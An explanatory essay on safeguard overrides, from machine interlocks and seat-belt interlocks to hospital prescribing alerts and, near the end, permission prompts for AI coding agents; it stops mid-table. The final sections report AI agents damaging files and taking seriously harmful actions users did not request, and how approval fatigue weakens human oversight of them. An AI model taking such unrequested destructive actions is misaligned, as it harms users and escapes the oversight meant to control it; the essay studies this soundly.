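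Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Defeated safeguards also seem to be common in Switzerland. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) cites a survey by the Swiss insurer Suva that found defeated devices in half of 300 companies.

### Defeated guards and injuries

None of these surveys measured how many injuries defeated guards cause. The 940 respondents in the first German survey estimated that defeated guards caused about a quarter of accidents. In the second survey, accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines, or at least 27 accidents had happened among them. Apfeld and colleagues warn that defeat may not have been the only cause. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that defeated guards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

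DGUV found that 37% of respondents from companies where managers tolerated defeating safeguards knew of an accident this had caused, compared with 18% from companies where managers did not. Tolerance may well lead to accidents, but the companies could also differ in other ways, such as how dangerous their machines are, and people who have seen an accident may be more likely to describe their managers as tolerant.

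To estimate properly how much harm comes from defeating guards, researchers would need to know how many hours people work with and without each guard on similar tasks, and how many injuries occur in each case. They would also have to count the injuries that working guards prevented, which don't appear in accident reports. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many guards obstruct work, but they only weakly support estimates of how many injuries would be avoided if people stopped defeating them.

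### Remove the reason before adding obstacles

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, treats defeating an interlock as foreseeable misuse. This includes anything people could reasonably be expected to do by hand or with easily available objects, such as coins, tape, screwdrivers and spare interlock tongues.

The standard includes a method for judging how tempting it is to defeat a guard, which DGUV's research institute developed. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the table and the order of decisions. A designer using the method would:

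1. List every task, including set-up, fault-finding and removing waste, and the operating modes in which the machine allows it.
2. Ask whether a person can do each task without defeating the guard.
3. Rate what the person would gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view, greater precision or fewer interruptions.
4. Remove or reduce that gain by changing the design or adding an operating mode.
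5. Make the interlock harder to defeat only if an incentive remains, for example by hiding the switch or welding its parts in place.

According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), a machine is not safe if a person cannot do a task without defeating the guard. Even a minor gain from defeating the guard indicates an incentive to do so.

In the 2013 edition of the standard, ISO titled the relevant chapter "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices". In a 2021 draft, ISO replaced "defeat possibilities" with "the motivation to defeat". Reducing the motivation is the right priority, because workers still have to clear the same jam when the switch is better hidden. If their reason is strong enough, they will look for another way round, just as the drivers did when they hung weights on their steering wheels.

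The method works only if designers know what people do with the machine, and they often don't. Apfeld and colleagues found that more than half of the companies had ignored operators' and maintenance workers' wishes when buying the machine. Haghighi and colleagues adapted the method for machines already in use, and five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines in Quebec. The practitioners rated their overall satisfaction with it at 82%, but the researchers did not test whether workers defeated fewer guards afterwards.

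### Clearing a jam at slow speed

Suppose a packaging machine folds cartons behind an interlocked door, and cartons jam ten times a shift. To find out where they catch, the operator has to watch the folding arm move, but the closed door hides the arm and opening the door stops it. Under ISO's method, this task counts as impossible without defeating the guard.

The designer could add a set-up mode. The operator turns a selector that disables automatic running, and can then open the door and move the arm with a hold-to-run control, which works only while it is pressed. In this example, the arm travels at 2.5 centimetres per second in set-up mode, compared with 1 metre per second normally.

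| | Guard defeated, full speed | Door open, set-up mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the operator see the jam?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Time for the arm to move 10 cm** | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| **If the operator lets go of the controls** | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops |
| **When the operator resumes production** | The guard may still be defeated | The door has to be closed |

An operator whose hand is 10 centimetres from the arm cannot pull it away in time at full speed, but at the lower speed the operator can see the arm coming and let go. The set-up mode gives operators the view that tempted them to defeat the guard, at much lower risk.

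The slow-running mode also has to be convenient. If changing mode means fetching a supervisor with a key and takes five minutes, ten jams a shift add 50 minutes of delay, and operators will again be tempted to put a spare tongue in the interlock switch. Slow running doesn't help with a fault that appears only at full speed, so the operator may need a window or a camera to see it. A hold-to-run control protects the person holding it better than it protects a colleague who reaches in from the other side, so the designer has to consider where other people might stand.

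### The car that would not start

In the 1970s American regulators tried to make drivers wear seat belts. Most new cars from 1972 on had a warning light and buzzer, which drivers silenced by leaving the belt buckled and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it. NHTSA therefore required 1974 model-year cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front had put on their belts.

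*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) describes an interlock that used sensors to detect whether someone was in the seat and a circuit to check the order of events. Before every start, the person had to sit down and then pull out or buckle the belt, so leaving it buckled behind the seat no longer got around the interlock.

NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that NHTSA had funded, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with warnings alone, not a significant difference. About a third said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

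That forecast was accurate. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed drivers of 1974 cars and found that 33% had a disabled interlock, usually because someone had unplugged the seat sensor. Another 13% left the interlock connected but got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Drivers complained that the belts were uncomfortable, inconvenient and unnecessary on short trips.

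The interlock also stopped drivers who had done nothing wrong. About 19% of drivers reported a malfunction, and roughly half of those were still driving with the fault. The most common complaint was that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. A heavy bag on the passenger seat could also prevent the car from starting, just as an unbelted passenger would. Even when the interlock worked properly, drivers had to buckle up just to idle the engine or move the car a few metres.

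Yet the interlock greatly increased belt use. Observers in 19 cities found that 64% of people in the front of 1974-model cars wore both lap and shoulder belts in February 1974. By November the share had fallen to 41%, but in 1973 models, which had only the light and buzzer, it never exceeded 6% during 1974. The 1974 models also had a new one-piece belt, which may explain some of the difference.

Public anger led Congress to prohibit NHTSA in October 1974 from requiring the interlock or a continuous buzzer. NHTSA settled for a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

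Belt use was far higher with the interlock than with its replacement, even after many drivers had defeated the interlock. But a safeguard that the public will not tolerate may not last long enough to do much good. The Phoenix test suggested a better compromise, which would have let drivers start the car unbelted but kept a light on until they buckled up. A circuit would have checked the order of events so that a belt buckled in advance did not turn the light off.

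In 2004 the National Academies reported that the law still prevented NHTSA from requiring such technologies, and that the agency was urging carmakers to fit stronger reminders voluntarily. *Drivers back stronger belt reminders* describes a later survey about milder interlocks, including ones that limit the car to 15 mph or turn off the radio. About half of the people who wore belts only some of the time said they would accept a reminder that became more insistent. These designs give drivers less reason to disconnect them, because a driver can still move a car out of the way at 15 mph, and a fault that keeps the radio off doesn't leave anyone stranded.

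### Overrides that end by themselves

Some drivers disliked buckling up for short trips, so they unplugged the seat sensor, which disabled the interlock on long trips too. Workers in the German survey similarly defeated a guard for one task and left it defeated during automatic running. Most could have restored it quickly, but nothing required them to. About 5% of operators did not know that the guard on their machine was defeated.

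A self-resetting override ends when the person releases a control, finishes the task or restarts the machine, whereas a lasting override continues until someone remembers to end it. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that interventions in automated systems should be temporary, so that users cannot forget to switch back. In one of his examples, a driver pauses automatic parking while small children walk past, and the car then resumes parking.

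The hold-to-run control resets itself within moments, and the EU's lane-keeping systems turn back on the next time the car starts. The valve at Wootton Bassett did not reset itself. People who switch off an AI agent's approval prompts for one tedious job may likewise leave them off for the next.

Self-resetting overrides let a faulty control turn back on. MCAS on the 737 MAX kept restarting after pilots interrupted it, and the Lufthansa crew near Bilbao needed the stall protection to stay off for the rest of the flight.

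An override should therefore last about as long as the reason for it. If a worker needs to see inside a machine for two minutes, the protection should return when the job is finished. If a sensor has failed, the override may have to last until someone repairs it, and until then everyone who uses the machine needs to be able to see that the protection is off.

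## What happens when an override is made harder: hospital trials and a simple model

Hospitals can test by experiment how people respond when an override is made harder, because thousands of clinicians use the same prescribing software and researchers can randomly give some of them a version that is harder to override. Accident inquiries and surveys rarely show what people would have done if an override had been harder.

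### How prescribing alerts work

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a set of rules. It may warn that the dose is unusual, that the patient is allergic to the drug, or that the drug interacts with another the patient is taking. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by clicking a button and sometimes by choosing a reason from a list.

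Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Another analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated a rate of 90% across 16 studies. Almost all the variation between those 16 studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average is a poor predictor of the rate at any particular hospital.

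A high override rate does not show that clinicians are making mistakes, because they can have sensible reasons to wait before following an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first.

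Judging whether an override was right requires reviewing the case, which researchers seldom do. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

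Hospitals can choose how difficult an override is. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes the usual levels. A passive alert shows information without interrupting the prescriber. A soft stop interrupts, but lets the prescriber continue after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order or requires another person's permission. If a pharmacist can give that permission, the order can still go through, so the hard stop is not a hard limit.

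### An alert that required a phone call

In August 2006 Brian Strom, Rita Schinnar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. They tested an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

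According to *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), the alert blocked an order for warfarin or the antibiotic if the patient was already taking the other. It told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and told those who urgently needed the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could also continue without a call by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did this only seven times. Clinicians in the control group got a phone call from a pharmacist about the risk instead of the blocking alert, which was already standard practice.

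The researchers counted a response as correct if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Blocking alert | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one** | 194 | 148 |
| **Clinicians involved** | 55 | 45 |
| **Patients involved** | 52 | 44 |
| **Drug not reordered within ten minutes** | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The effect was very large, but it faded. Clinicians responded best in the first three months, and then the rate declined steadily. The two groups still differed when the trial ended.

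The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because it would exclude any order that a clinician in the control group cancelled after a later call from the pharmacist. The measure also counted every abandoned order as a success, even though some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year were still receiving the combination.

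The university's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007 because three patients in the alert group had received a drug late and a fourth had missed one. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delayed or missed treatment could have caused. Before the trial, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

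If clinicians with the alert had responded at the control group's rate, they would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped roughly 85 more orders, but it also caused four known delays in treatment. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the number of people who avoided the combination was far below 85, and about one patient in 13 had treatment delayed. The researchers had not checked how many of the patients who received both drugs went on to bleed, so they could not tell whether the alert did more good than harm.

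The board had good reason to stop the trial, since it could see the delays but had no evidence that the alert had prevented any injuries. This does not prove that requiring a phone call is always too burdensome. The alert's wording may have been part of the problem, because it did not explain how to order warfarin for a patient who had to stay on the antibiotic.

### An alert that required only an answer

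The same team tested a milder alert at about the same time. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can also cause bleeding. The control group had a commercial passive alert, and the other group had one that required a response. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding the second alert.

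The extra step did not help. Clinicians abandoned the order after 25% of the new alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). After statistical adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 22% higher with the new alert, but the uncertainty range ran from 31% lower to more than twice as high. The new alert may therefore have a modest benefit, but one much smaller than that of the blocking alert.

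The milder alert shows that adding a step to an override doesn't necessarily change what people decide. A prescriber can enter a poor reason as quickly as a good one. The trials involved different drugs and compared the new alerts with different kinds of standard practice, so they don't establish that clinicians will change an order to avoid a phone call but not to avoid typing a reason.

### What later studies found

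*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies, most of which found improvements. Only four compared hard stops directly with soft stops. In three, the hard stop worked better. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, both worked better than no alert but did not differ from each other. None of the four compared how often the two designs harmed patients, although harm to patients was the reason the Philadelphia trial was stopped. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish studies of hard stops they abandoned, so the published results could look too favourable.

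Some hard stops led to workarounds. In one study described in TechTarget's account of the review, researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below an alert's threshold. American safety guidance also once recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains why the guidance dropped this advice. A randomized trial and other studies found that the restriction did not reduce such errors, and clinicians reported borrowing colleagues' logins to get their work done.

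Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of override difficulty in a much larger study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. They analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai.

| Level | What a doctor had to do to keep the prescription | Flagged | Not issued |
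|---|---|---|---|
| **Reminder** | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| **Warning** | Give a reason, which a pharmacist sometimes reviewed | 68,341 | 54% |
| **Mandatory** | Not allowed | 3,427 | 97% |

Difficulty was not the only cause of these large differences, because the hospital set the levels according to the type of problem. Most warnings were about doses and quantities, while prescriptions for an unapproved or unsuitable condition usually got only a reminder. A doctor may readily correct a wrong dose but have firm reasons for choosing the drug. This could also explain why requiring a reason seemed to work in Shanghai but not in Philadelphia.

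One change at the Shanghai hospital improved prescribing without making any override harder. The ordering software recorded a nasal spray's dose as sprays per nostril, but the checking software treated the same number as the total for both nostrils. Doctors who kept the default setting for young children were therefore prescribing twice the recommended dose, and no alert appeared. Pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the whole year, the hospital stopped 15,113 of them, 37% of all the prescriptions it stopped.

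### When a harder override is worth it

None of these studies gives a designer a rule for deciding how hard an override should be. A simple model can show what such a rule would depend on. Suppose a protection system has an easy override, and its designers are considering a harder one. All the numbers here are illustrative:

- People use the easy override in 90% of spurious activations and 30% of genuine ones.
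- They use the harder override in 50% of spurious activations and 5% of genuine ones.

If 200 of every 1,000 activations are spurious, people with the easy override miss 20 overrides they should have made and make 240 they should not have made. With the harder override, they miss 100 and make 40 mistaken ones. The total number of errors falls from 260 to 140. The result changes if more of the activations are spurious:

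| Share of activations that are spurious | Errors per 1,000 with the easy override | With the harder override | With no override |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 292 | 68 | 40 |
| **20%** | 260 | 140 | 200 |
| **50%** | 200 | 275 | 500 |
| **90%** | 120 | 455 | 900 |

To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of activations that are spurious. Making the override harder reduces correct overrides by 40 percentage points, which adds 0.40 × *s* missed overrides per activation. It also reduces mistaken overrides by 25 points, which removes 0.25 × (1 − *s*) errors per activation. The two are equal when *s* is 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 38%. If both kinds of error do the same harm, the harder override is better only when *s* is below that level.

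The errors usually do different amounts of harm. In general, the harder override is better if:

**share genuine × fall in mistaken overrides × loss from each mistaken override**

is greater than

**share spurious × fall in correct overrides × loss from each missed override**

The break-even point in this example rises from 38% to 86% if a mistaken override does ten times as much harm as a missed one, and drops to 6% if the reverse is true.

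In the model, if losses are equal, having no override is best when fewer than about 9% of activations are spurious, the easy override is best above 38%, and the harder override is best in between. The harder override is best in that range only because it deters mistaken overrides more than correct ones. It cuts mistaken overrides by 83%, from 30% of genuine activations to 5%, and correct overrides by 44%. If it cut both by the same proportion, it would amount to a partial ban, and either the easy override or no override would always do at least as well, whatever the losses.

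Designers rarely have the numbers needed to use the model. In the trial of the blocking alert, reordering fell from 86.5% to 42.8%, but the researchers did not report the fall separately for patients who needed both drugs and those who did not. The share of spurious alerts is easier to estimate, but it depends on what counts as spurious. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about newer anticoagulants, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. An alert can also be factually correct, but the order should still go ahead because the patient needs the drug despite the danger. For prescribing, the model should count these alerts as spurious too.

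### Delay and learning

The model treats an override as either made or missed, but delaying a correct override can also do harm. Suppose the harder design delays every correct override that people still make, and each delay does a fifth as much harm as a missed override. The break-even point then drops from 38% to 33%. If the danger is urgent, a delay may do as much harm as a missed override, and the harder design looks much worse.

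A Californian children's hospital introduced a hard stop that caused delays without any apparent benefit. To save money, it made every order for intravenous paracetamol expire after 24 hours, so that doctors would have to reconsider it. The hospital went on using about as much of the drug as before. When an order expired, nurses had to find a prescriber to renew it, and staff reported that patients in pain had waited for their medicine. The hospital removed the rule after a year. It is not surprising that the rule did little to change doctors' decisions, because the extra work fell partly on nurses, who did not decide whether a patient needed the drug.

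The model also keeps people's responses constant over time. In Philadelphia, the effect of the blocking alert weakened within months, although the trial could not show why. Clinicians may have learned the quickest way to get an order through the pharmacy, or those who triggered later alerts may have had better reasons for their orders. A hospital that tests a harder override for only a few weeks could therefore overestimate its long-term benefit.

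Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses below an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would be more useful than tracking the override rate, which could fall either because clinicians stopped making mistaken overrides or because they gave up on correct ones.

Difficulty also adds up across alerts. One phone call about a dangerous combination may be acceptable, but twenty a day would leave a doctor less time for patients. One study in the review by Powers and colleagues linked clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared. Tang and colleagues recommend blocking only prescriptions that a patient must not have, requiring a revision or a reason for problems with doses, and using reminders for lower risks. That is consistent with the model, provided the more serious alerts are also accurate. But *Integrating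 clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, notes that only single-site studies have shown this kind of tiered system to be feasible.

### Obstacles that add information

Designers can make an override harder in ways that also help people decide whether to use it.

| What the designer adds | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
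| **Extra clicks or a wait** | Time to reconsider | Costs the same whether the override is right or wrong |
| **A stated reason** | A record that others can review | People can enter anything |
| **A quick route for recognised exceptions** | Less delay for common correct overrides | People can claim an exception that does not apply |
| **A second opinion** | The judgement of someone who may know more | Delay and staff time |
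| **A suggested alternative** | An easy way to accept the alert | Works only if there is a good alternative |

Requiring a reason is easy, but there is little evidence that it stops mistaken overrides. It had no measurable benefit in the Philadelphia trial. In Shanghai, the hospital issued 97% of the prescriptions for which doctors had documented a reason. Reasons can still help designers improve an alert, as the answers about kidney disease did, but only if they are specific. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common answers such as "Will monitor" explained little about why clinicians had overridden an alert.

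Requiring a reason for an override may work better if the requirement appears only when danger is more likely. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a trial of this approach for opioid painkillers. Clinicians must justify certain risky prescriptions, such as a high dose, only if the patient is at elevated risk of an overdose. In the model, this should raise the share of genuine activations before it makes the override harder. The trial has not yet reported results.

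A second opinion can distinguish right overrides from wrong ones much better than a text box can. At the Shanghai hospital, pharmacists who were online reviewed some of the reasons doctors gave for keeping a flagged prescription. They replied in time in 1,089 cases and approved 868 of the prescriptions (80%). Of the approved prescriptions, 3% were not issued, compared with 63% of the 220 that pharmacists disapproved. If the pharmacists were usually right, their review stopped many mistaken overrides and hardly any correct ones. But the study did not compare their decisions with patient outcomes, and they reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions.

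The hospital also limited the delay by having the system let a prescription through if a pharmacist did not reply within 30 seconds. Doctors could reject a pharmacist's disapproval by documenting their reasons, and did so 60 times. This made the second opinion a soft limit, whereas the alert in Philadelphia blocked the order until the clinician got through to the pharmacy or recorded the one accepted exception. But 295 of the 1,384 reviews timed out, so the protection depended on how busy the pharmacists were.

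Designers can also make it easier to ask for help. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a randomized trial in which some alerts include a button for requesting a specialist pharmacist's review of the prescription. A prescriber who is unsure can press it without looking up a number or waiting on the phone. But prescribers who are sure have less reason to use it, even though some of them will be wrong.

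Another approach is to make the alert easier to accept. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the unsuitable drug by default and offers to order naproxen, which those genes do not affect in the same way. The prescriber can still override the alert, but does not have to work out what to prescribe instead.

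The best choice depends partly on how quickly each error does harm. If a patient needs a drug immediately and the danger builds over several doses, the software could release the first dose and ask a pharmacist to review the order before the next. If a single dose could kill, the review has to happen before the first dose, and the hospital needs someone available to answer at any hour.

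## How well people review and override learned systems

The prescribing alerts in the hospital trials followed rules that people had written. A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training data, so there may be no written rule to check when its output looks wrong. Researchers have measured how well people override such systems mainly by studying algorithms that score job applicants or families, and AI agents that ask permission before they act on a computer.

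### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms spent weeks training new workers, yet half of those who left were gone within 99 days. To find people who would stay longer, the firms began using an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers had related to their performance at work. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone they wanted.

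Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends.

The researchers then looked at "exceptions", in which a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The mix of applicants affects how many exceptions are possible, so they divided each manager's exceptions by the most that manager could have made. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner.

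Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken confidence. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test did not capture, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

The result has other possible explanations. The researchers could not see job offers, so they would have counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. At the six firms that supplied output data, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour.

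They also compared applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month with the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on.

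These results show that managers' exceptions did harm on average. Some exceptions may still have been right, so the results don't show that a ban would be best. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they saw little of how their exceptions turned out and had little chance to improve.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite its name, this was a soft limit, because a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

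The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros by mistake, making some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how workers respond to errors. In a dataset of 11,802 referrals, they recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
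|---|---|
| **All cases shown as mandatory** | 66% |
| **Cases shown as mandatory by mistake** | 57% |
| **Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low** | Almost 60% |
| **Other cases shown a score of 11 to 15** | About 30% |

The workers did take the score into account. After the algorithm was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, up from 58%, while still investigating about 45% of cases overall. But they departed from the score more often when it was wrong.

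Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When they investigated cases in the 11 to 15 band with scores that were too low, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other cases in the band. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the highest band, and workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly shown as mandatory. Requiring a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some correct overrides, but the study had no comparison group without that requirement.

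In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the algorithm would have produced with the correct data. The study therefore shows that workers can notice the effects of bad data. It provides much less evidence that they can tell when an algorithm with good data has made a poor prediction.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The Allegheny workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could see if the algorithm had missed a parent's earlier involvement with child welfare services. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, but the test was working normally and they had no comparable way to tell when its prediction was wrong.

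The studies also measured different things. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who often overruled the test with those who rarely did. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether workers were more likely to override wrong scores than correct ones. The same person could do badly on the first measure and well on the second, for example by overriding most of the wrong scores but also too many of the correct ones.

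The workers' experience may also have mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and ask whether people who start the job with the score would do as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation generally weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Their paper draws heavily on older research into other kinds of automation, and the evidence about AI agents is still early.

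### Approving more and commenting less

AI coding agents are programs that use language models to write software, edit files and run commands. Many submit their work as a "pull request", a proposed change that a person reviews before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025.

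Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments suggests habituation: reviewers had begun to approve by reflex. But the agents were also updated during those months. If their code improved, careful reviewers would have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. To separate the two explanations, they would need to know how often reviewers approved code with a known fault when they started and after they had gained experience.

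### Why people approve almost every prompt

Code review happens after an agent has finished a piece of work. Many agents also show approval prompts before actions such as running a command, where a person can refuse permission and so override the agent before it acts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

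Like the override rates for hospital alerts, the 97% figure does not prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, though it has several possible causes. A plan is in ordinary language, so people can compare it with what they wanted. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but few people have such preferences about routine commands like listing files.

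Even people who read a command can find it hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The researchers collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what the command would do to the files.

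Many people stop permission prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

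As with a defeated machine guard, people who bypass the checks avoid many harmless interruptions but also lose the one that might have mattered.

### One dangerous command among many

To find out how often people stop a harmful action, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

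The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a language model that decides whether an action should go ahead, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
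| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers would have added very little because they tended to miss the same commands as the check, and a second safeguard is most useful when its errors are independent of the first's. They refused about 5% of the commands the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

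Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot be the main explanation for the low average refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

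The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what a command did and may well have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the automated check to catch than the ambiguous actions that agents take in practice. The study also did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which a full comparison would require.

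Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is limited because users chose their mode and a language model graded the harm. People may have approved actions by hand because their work was riskier. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

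### Prompts that are easier to judge

Independent research supports the view that ordinary prompts are a weak safeguard, but it also suggests that people do much better with more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file looked acceptable, but the agent had earlier copied individual invoice records into that file.

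Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
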